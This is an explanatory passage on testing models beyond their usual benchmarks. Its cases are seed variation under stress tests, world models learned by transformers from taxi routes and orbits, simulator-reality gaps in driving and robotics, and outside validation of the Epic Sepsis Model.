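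Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Before training, a computer fills a network with random numbers generated from an arbitrary starting value called a seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the seed. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The researchers then gave all 50 a *stress test*, which checks a model under a condition the usual test does not cover. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one copy in six would score above 22% and one in six below 17%.

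The copies with slightly higher scores on the usual test were not reliably better on the altered pictures. A copy's performance on one kind of alteration, such as pixelation, was also a poor predictor of its performance on another, such as motion blur. The straight line that Recht and colleagues found related original scores to new ones across a decade of different models, but among copies of a single model, the original score hardly predicted the new one.

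No internal score can distinguish between such copies, because held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and the copies are wrong equally often on that source. A larger internal test would only measure the tie more precisely. Even if it found that one copy was better by 0.05 points, that would not show how the copy handles pixelation. In the epidemic example, more early counts would not help either, because both versions predict the same early counts. Doctors could settle the question by measuring how long patients remain infectious, which is information from outside the data the forecasters fitted.

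Bigger models lose less accuracy on altered pictures, but their accuracy can still vary from copy to copy. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first learned from another 300 million pictures. The copies averaged 86.2% on the usual test and 55.5% on pixelated pictures. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the usual test.

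They found similar effects in systems meant for practical use. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in their results on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on pictures from familiar cameras. Two copies estimated risk almost identically for the familiar cameras but gave quite different estimates for the new one. In another experiment, they trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a copy linked each job with women and the share of workers in that job who are women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could not have known from the task score alone how much a copy relied on gender.

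The pixelated pictures differed from the usual test pictures only in being pixelated, so pixelation caused the drop in accuracy. The experiment doesn't measure how many pixelated pictures a system will receive in use, so someone has to check pictures from the actual cameras. Weighting the accuracy on each kind of picture by its share then gives a typical copy's overall accuracy, which is 75.3% if 1% of the pictures are pixelated and 59.0% if 30% are, assuming the rest resemble the usual test pictures.

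### A street map learned from taxi routes

A stress test covers only the changes its designers thought of. A model that represents its surroundings accurately should also cope with many other changes, so some researchers test the representation directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a case where the correct representation is known to be the street map of Manhattan.

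Researchers turned data on New York taxi rides into sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of each move. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next move. The models never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 streets between them. The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and one on random wandering.

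The models did very well by ordinary standards. The next move they ranked as most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. The shortest-route model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

Vafa and colleagues used a board game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A tester has to look at longer sequences of moves to detect that the program isn't tracking the board.

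They therefore designed two tests. The *compression* test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi is in the same situation after either route, so the same continuations are legal. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after only one of the routes.

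The *distinction* test compares two routes that leave the taxi in different situations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

Vafa and colleagues also added detours. At each move, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal move at a fixed probability, and the model then had to find its way from the new position. They made sure that a valid route always remained.

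| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour per move | Valid routes, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each move reduced the shortest-route model's success from 99% to 69%. Whether this matters to a taxi company depends on how often its drivers leave the suggested route, which the experiment did not measure.

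Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. The map from the random-wandering model had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to routes from the true map at the model's error rate. The map they drew from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models had not recovered a coherent map.

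Language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently. These scores are out of date, as the models were from 2024 or earlier.

### A reply from inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagreed with Vafa and colleagues about the random-wandering model. Vafa and colleagues had judged it mainly by its output, but a model can make a wrong turn because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on a correct map. Beckmann and colleagues therefore examined the network's internal activity.

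They found a pattern of activity for each intersection. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. Because a pattern may be present without affecting what the network does, they then replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would be right from the other intersection. With the pattern of a random intersection, this happened in only 8% of cases, so the model had a good map and used it to choose its moves.

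It was weak at keeping track of its position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current position fades, the pattern for a different intersection can take over. The model then makes a move that may be legal there but not where the taxi is. This was most likely to happen late in a ride that was still far from its destination, which was rare in training. Training rides started nine moves from their destination, while the rides used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of these longer rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe detour test, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

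This raises a question of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The compression test was meant to show whether a model recognises that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed the test. Yet in all 146, the network's activity after both routes identified the correct intersection. The model went wrong later, while continuing the route. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the starting points and destinations in its version of the taxi test, so that models would not fail merely because a trip required planning further ahead than in training.

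The reply does not vindicate the other two models. By the same 90% standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the varying-traffic one. In the severe detour test, these models succeeded on 0% and 0.2% of rides, failures that their nearly perfect record of legal moves had not predicted.

A model can give wrong directions because its map is bad or because it has lost track of its position, and the two faults need different repairs. The shortest-route model needs more varied routes to learn the streets, while the random-wandering model may need practice on long rides. Behaviour alone can also mislead about which model has the better map. A smaller model trained on random wandering succeeded on 77.5% of rides in the severe detour test, compared with 63.1% for the large one, but Beckmann and colleagues attribute the difference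 to the smaller model losing track of its position less often, not to a better map.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Another way to test a representation is to see whether it helps with a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model trained to predict orbits learns something like what Johannes Kepler knew or what Isaac Newton knew. Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems.

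Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it 1% of the correct forces for our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law states that the force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas for the model's predictions, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers applied the same method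 to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time, so the method was sound. The transformer probably had not adopted the strange formulas as laws, because a search that must return some formula will return an odd one when the predictions follow no simple rule.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, the models often placed pieces wrongly but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns. They considered this an advantage because confusing two such intersections does no immediate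 harm.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure on orbits to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity.

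Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun, and gave the model ordinary numbers instead of codes. They also varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. A model limited to two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but the model encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. It had become a Kepler rather than a Newton.

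The model with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. That choice would be good as long as planets stayed on their orbits. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, but the force would still depend only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that encode forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

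Their result narrows the conclusion from the 2025 study. Transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but accurate prediction does not ensure that they do. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, notes that researchers can also recover the law with a network designed to represent bodies and the forces between each pair. It warns that building in physics too rigidly can hide the effect researchers hope to discover.

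Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from the network's activity, but unlike Beckmann and colleagues, they did not edit that activity to test whether the network used the force. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that this distinction matters, because improving a model's readout of a physical quantity, or its estimate of acceleration at one moment, did not automatically make its long forecasts more reliable.

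Forecasts improved more when the model had to use mechanics to produce them. Two models received the same pair of pictures of a swinging pendulum and predicted the next 20 seconds. One repeatedly predicted features of the next picture. The other estimated the pendulum's position and speed once, then calculated its motion from equations whose details it had learned. The typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the model that predicted features and 13 degrees for the one that used equations. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the errors were about 65 and 3 degrees. The benefits did not extend to every change in the physical conditions. The pendulums, like the planets, were simulated, so how far these results apply to real ones depends on how well the simulator matches them.

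## Comparing simulators with physical tests

A simulator is a program that computes what a system would sense and what would follow from its actions. Developers of driverless cars and robots depend on simulators to repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a simulator is a second representation of the world, so it needs validating too. If the engineers at Thule had tested their warning system against a simulated sky, they would probably have left the moon out of the simulation for the same reason they left it out of the design, and the system would have passed.

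The *reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the corresponding physical situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that this gap can cause. If the simulator is easier than reality, the system may pass a test that it would fail on the road. This *false confidence* can put a dangerous vehicle into service. A flaw in the simulator can also cause a *false alarm*, a failure that would not happen on the road, which wastes engineers' time.

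### Where the gap comes from

The gap has several sources, which researchers measure in different ways.

| Source | What can differ from reality | How researchers measure the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Image quality, noise, reflections, the effect of rain | Compare real and simulated recordings of the same scene, or the number of objects a detector finds in each |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration, braking, steering | Give a real and a simulated vehicle identical commands and compare their paths and speeds |
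| Other road users | How drivers and pedestrians move and react | Compare speeds, distances and near-collisions with those in recorded traffic |
| Choice of scenarios | Which situations the test includes, and how often | Rebuild real crashes and compare them with the originals, or stage simulated scenarios with a real vehicle |

A small difference between a simulator and the real world can matter more than a large one. Suppose a simulated car stops after 20 metres, 30 centimetres short of an obstacle. If the real car needs 2% more distance, it hits the obstacle, even though a 2% error would usually be considered small. By contrast, making the simulated images much more realistic may not change how the car drives.

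Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 on the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving, and selected 235 from 4,195 results. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it. The main concern was perception in 84 studies, the driving scenario in 51, the vehicle's physical response in 21, and the behaviour of traffic participants in 15. Another 22 dealt with the system as a whole, and 42 covered several aspects equally.

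Nearly all the studies reported some kind of evaluation, and 132 compared simulation directly with reality. But only 55 used a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real, and 40 used one in which none of the three was real. Of the 55, 50 included experiments with physical vehicles or equipment, and the other five used recordings.

A study of camera images does not need a real steering wheel, so these figures do not mean that the other 180 studies were inadequate. Testing a claim about how a car drives takes more than a fixed recording, because each turn of the wheel changes what the camera records next. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that only 61 studies measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They could not determine how many had traced a flaw in the simulator to a changed test result.

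### One small car tested in four ways

An earlier experiment did trace such flaws. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving systems through matching courses in four ways:

- **Software simulation:** a computer generated both the sensor data and the car's movements.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a physical car drove around a room, but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
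- **Mixed reality:** the physical car used its own sensors, and software added virtual objects to their data.
- **Physical world:** the car, the sensors and the obstacles were all real.

The car was a Donkey Car, a small model vehicle that researchers often use for such work. It carried a camera and a depth sensor. Motion-capture cameras tracked it to within a millimetre, so the simulator could keep its virtual car in the same position as the real one.

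The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. It had learned from 50 laps in the first of two rooms. The modular system located obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

Of the three courses, the easy one had two obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third was in a second room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

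| Driving system and course | Physical world | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
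| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The software simulation gave a false alarm for the end-to-end system on the hard course, but false confidence for the same system in the new room and for the modular system on the hard course. A developer therefore could not have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator was always too strict or always too lenient.

The hybrid tests helped to find the cause. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the car's movements were real, but the end-to-end system still failed every run on the hard course, so the simulated images were probably the problem. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The network had been trained on real images, so the simulated ones were unlike its training data. In the new room, the real surroundings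 were also unlike the training data, but the simulation probably didn't show this problem because it left out much of what the camera would see.

For the modular system, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs on the hard course. Its failures had come from sensing errors, and the simulated sensor was too accurate to produce them.

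The simulated car also moved incorrectly. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 0.87 metres further than the real car, which travelled 2.87 metres. Its left turns were 0.81 metres too tight, compared with 0.16 metres for right turns, and the researchers suspect that someone calibrated the model on right turns. These errors were large but do not seem to have decided the results. Once the planner knew where the obstacles were, the simulated car followed nearly the same path as the real one.

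Mixed reality matched the number of physical failures in all six rows, partly because most of each image was real, which left less room for simulation errors. The samples are small. If the modular system failed equally often in simulation and reality, chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 to 0 about 8% of the time. The corresponding probability for the end-to-end system's 5 to 0 split is under 1%. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a model car indoors and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, and they did not test whether the results apply to full-size vehicles.

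### A stunt car that hardly leaned

A comparison with physical tests can also reveal an unexpected fault in the simulator. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. Its developers had reported a success rate of 90.11%, but only on dry asphalt and from one starting state.

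The new study ran 1,152 simulated trials with different weather, starting states and timings. The car completed the turn in 18.7% of them. In 16.9%, it also met a second condition, that it had stopped spinning and sliding when the manoeuvre ended. The researchers then chose settings that the simulator predicted to be safe and performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in a car park.

| Measurement | Simulation (average of accepted trials) | First real run | Second real run |
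|---|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak lean of the body | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

The simulated car's change of direction matched the real car's well, but its sideways acceleration and body lean were inconsistent with each other. In a real car, stronger sideways acceleration makes the body lean more. The simulated car accelerated sideways 3.5 to 11 times as hard as the real one, yet leaned only about a tenth as much. Speed cannot explain the smaller lean, because the simulated car was faster and should have leaned further. Chandra Shekar and colleagues concluded that the simulated suspension was probably too stiff.

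The paper's claim that neither the simulated nor the real data alone would have revealed this defect is slightly too strong. Even on the simulator's best road surface, friction would limit sideways acceleration to about 9 m/s², so an engineer could have found the simulated 17 m/s² suspicious without a real car. But the real measurements of lean were what pointed to the suspension.

The defect also casts doubt on some of the simulated failures. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, every trial failed, which the researchers attributed to the car still settling on its suspension. If the simulator models the suspension badly, some of those failures may be false alarms. Two successful runs at settings chosen for safety cannot resolve this, because nobody has tested a real car at the settings that failed in simulation.

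### Judging a robot simulator by correlation

Robotics researchers often want to use a simulator to choose between *policies*, programs that turn a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. To check whether such choices would be sound, they run several policies both in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the success rates.

Researchers usually report two numbers. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the pairs of simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real success rate. They average these differences over all the policies, and 0 is a perfect score.

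Here is an invented example with four policies and two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 45% | 65% |
| Policy B | 60% | 35% | 70% |
| Policy C | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Policy D | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average size of error | | 21 points | 6 points |

Simulator X has perfect scores for correlation and ranking, although it shows policy A failing 55% of the time instead of 20%. Simulator Y is much closer to the real rates but ranks policy B above policy A, when A is actually better. Their real success rates differ by 0.20, so Y's MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.10. A developer who trusted Y would choose B, which succeeds 20 percentage points less often than A in reality.

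Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out how large such a loss can be when a reader knows only the published number. If the simulator has a single favourite among K policies, then

loss ≤ K × MMRV / 2

When a developer chooses the wrong policy, the best policy and the chosen one each have a violation at least as large as the loss. The MMRV averages these violations over K policies, so the loss can be at most K × MMRV / 2. For simulator Y this limit is 4 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.20, exactly what the developer lost. The corresponding limit for a correlation r is √(K(1 − r²)/2), which is 0.58 for Y. Knowing only that the correlation was 0.91, the developer could not have ruled out a loss of 50 points.

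A correlation between simulated and physical results guarantees less as the number of policies grows. With 15 or more policies, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing about how close the chosen policy is to the best. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation, and none guaranteed a choice within five points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a choice 14.4 points below the best.

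These are worst cases, and the losses that Viola could calculate from published results were usually much smaller. But in one comparison, choosing a policy for each task with SIMPLER, a widely used physics simulator for robot arms, lost 41.5 points on average. Using a single policy for every task, the one with the best overall record, would have lost 25.5. When researchers pool several tasks, the correlation can also be high just because the simulator reproduces which tasks are hard, and that does not help anyone choose between policies.

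*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 runs on real robots. Five policies attempted nine tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, under four kinds of change: altered lighting or image quality, rearranged objects, reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects. REALM matched the real runs best, with an average correlation of 0.79 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.030. SIMPLER, which did not cover unfamiliar objects, had a correlation of 0.40 and an MMRV of 0.128.

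The averages hide large differences. A third simulator, VLA-Arena, gave the five policies the same ranking as the real-robot tests when the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the images changed. On real robots, unfamiliar objects lowered the policies' performance most, followed by rearranged ones. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena rearranged objects had the largest effect, so a developer using it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

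The real measurements are uncertain too. Each real success rate in this study came from about 45 runs, so the measured rates of two equally good policies could easily differ by 15 points by chance. Viola found the same problem in four earlier sets of real trials, which were so small that even a perfect simulator could not have guaranteed choosing a policy within five points of the best.

### Simulators learned from video

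Physics simulators take a lot of work to build because someone has to model every object. Developers can instead train a video model to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. Such a simulator is itself learned, so it may fail in situations unlike its training videos.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a simulator's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately on familiar kinds of tasks, but it predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed. In the simulation, an object sometimes appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

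The team also used the simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, someone tells the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!", and its gripper touches a person's hand. The team then recreated the scene with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This use of a simulator does not require accurate rankings or success rates, because one reproducible failure is enough to show that a fault exists.

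Some newer video simulators predict success rates more closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 points. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, except that it tied two whose real results differed by a single success.

Other video models are too optimistic. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed it lifting the carton cleanly. The suggested cause is that the training videos mostly showed successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two such models overestimated success most for the weaker versions of a policy, which made the weak and strong versions look more alike. That comparison used a physics simulator as its reference, so it does not measure the error against real robots. Overestimating success is worse for safety than underestimating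 it, because it hides failures in the policies that fail most.

The judge that scores the videos can add its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it occasionally reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. *ProWorld* (2026) added simulated failures to the video model's training, which reduced the number of false successes in its videos.

### Rankings and failure rates

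A developer choosing between two versions of a system needs a simulator that ranks them correctly. Showing that a system is safe enough to use requires knowing its actual failure rate, because even the best version may still be dangerous. Correlation and MMRV don't show whether a simulator gets that rate right, since a simulator that reports half the true failure rate for every version would still score perfectly on both.

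Some studies, such as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) on a surgical robot, therefore also report the average difference between simulated and real success rates. This average can still mislead when errors in opposite directions cancel. Simulator Y's success rate is 15 points too low for policy A and 10 points too high for policy B, but its average difference over the four policies is only about −1 point.

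To estimate a real failure rate, testers can repeat some simulated scenarios physically and count how often the results agree. Let *s* be the share of scenarios that the system fails in simulation, *a* the share of those failures that also occur physically, and *b* the share of simulated passes that turn into physical failures. Then

real failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a car fails 1% of simulated scenarios, half of those failures also occur on a test track, and 3% of the simulated passes fail on the track. The real failure rate is 0.5% + 2.97%, or about 3.5%, and most of it comes from scenarios that the car passed in simulation. Engineers who repeat only the simulated failures, the ones they most want to fix, will never measure how often simulated passes fail on the track. In their mapping of the field, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired tests that report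 all four combinations of passing and failing in simulated and physical tests.

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic for driverless miles also applies to *b*. To show with 95% confidence that *b* is at most 1 in 10,000, testers would have to repeat about 30,000 randomly chosen passes without a failure. Developers can reduce this number only with other evidence, such as evidence that the simulator's errors are too small to change the result except in scenarios where the car barely passes.

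Scenarios designed to provoke failures are good for finding faults, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary driving unless testers reweight the results. The weights have to come from records of real traffic, because engineers can simulate a child running into the street without knowing how often it happens.

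## Testing medical prediction models at new hospitals

A medical prediction model is easier to test in its real setting than a self-driving car or a robot. Hospital records contain the information the model needs, and they later show which patients became ill. Researchers can therefore run the model without showing its predictions to anyone, then compare those predictions with what happened.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a much-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Quick treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell early whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff receive an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance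 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the model "perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care".

### The first outside tests

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre, which was not one of the three, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 67% of those in which sepsis developed, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

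Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said such a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. But the AUROC summarises performance at every threshold, so the choice of 6 cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases. TechTarget describes a similar trade-off in a study at five other hospitals, where version 1 of the model was more accurate than simpler scoring rules at high thresholds but gave later warnings and missed more cases.

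Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model raised alarms in 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else the staff could be doing.

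### Predictions made after treatment had begun

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two explanations for the tool's lower accuracy, both from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when.

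Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score can rise because of that suspicion. Researchers call this *label leakage* because the inputs contain information about the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan by changing which predictions counted.

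| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. The model did no better than chance at warning doctors who had not yet responded. Much of its accuracy seems to have come from what the staff did, as with the hip-fracture network that had learned which patients went to which scanner.

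Leakage accounts for only part of the decline. Prediction is also harder early in a hospital stay, when fewer test results are available. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. When they excluded predictions made after treatment began, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. As a rough estimate, the lack of early data explains 0.09 of Epic's drop and the reliance on orders explains the remaining 0.06.

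All three rows of the table come from the same group of patients at one hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.47. An outside test can overstate a model's performance if it repeats the developer's choice of which predictions to count.

### What counts as sepsis

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the disagreement was over the definition and timing of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite another outside test that supports this. It used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. But the test was also run at a different hospital, so it does not isolate the effect of the definition.

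Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by scoring one model against three definitions. They used version 2 of the model, which Epic released in 2022, and trained it on records from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The model then ran in silent mode, computing scores without showing them to staff, during 198,494 patient encounters.

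| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alarms that were correct at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model was trained on cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Its alarms were correct less often for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3, however, because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality figures could therefore judge the same scores differently from a doctor who wants to know whom to treat.

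All three definitions are rules that a computer can apply to records. Sepsis-3, for instance, requires organ dysfunction around the time that doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated would count as not having had it. This raises a question of construct validity, because the model scores better when it agrees with a rule that depends on doctors noticing the illness.

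### Hospitals with different patients

Performance also varies when the definition stays the same. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 of the model at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did.

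The AUROC compares a random patient who develops sepsis with a random one who does not, so it depends on how different those two patients are. A high rate of sepsis does not in itself lower it. In an emergency department, the patient without sepsis may have a sprained ankle, while in intensive care nearly everyone has failing organs or abnormal test results. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

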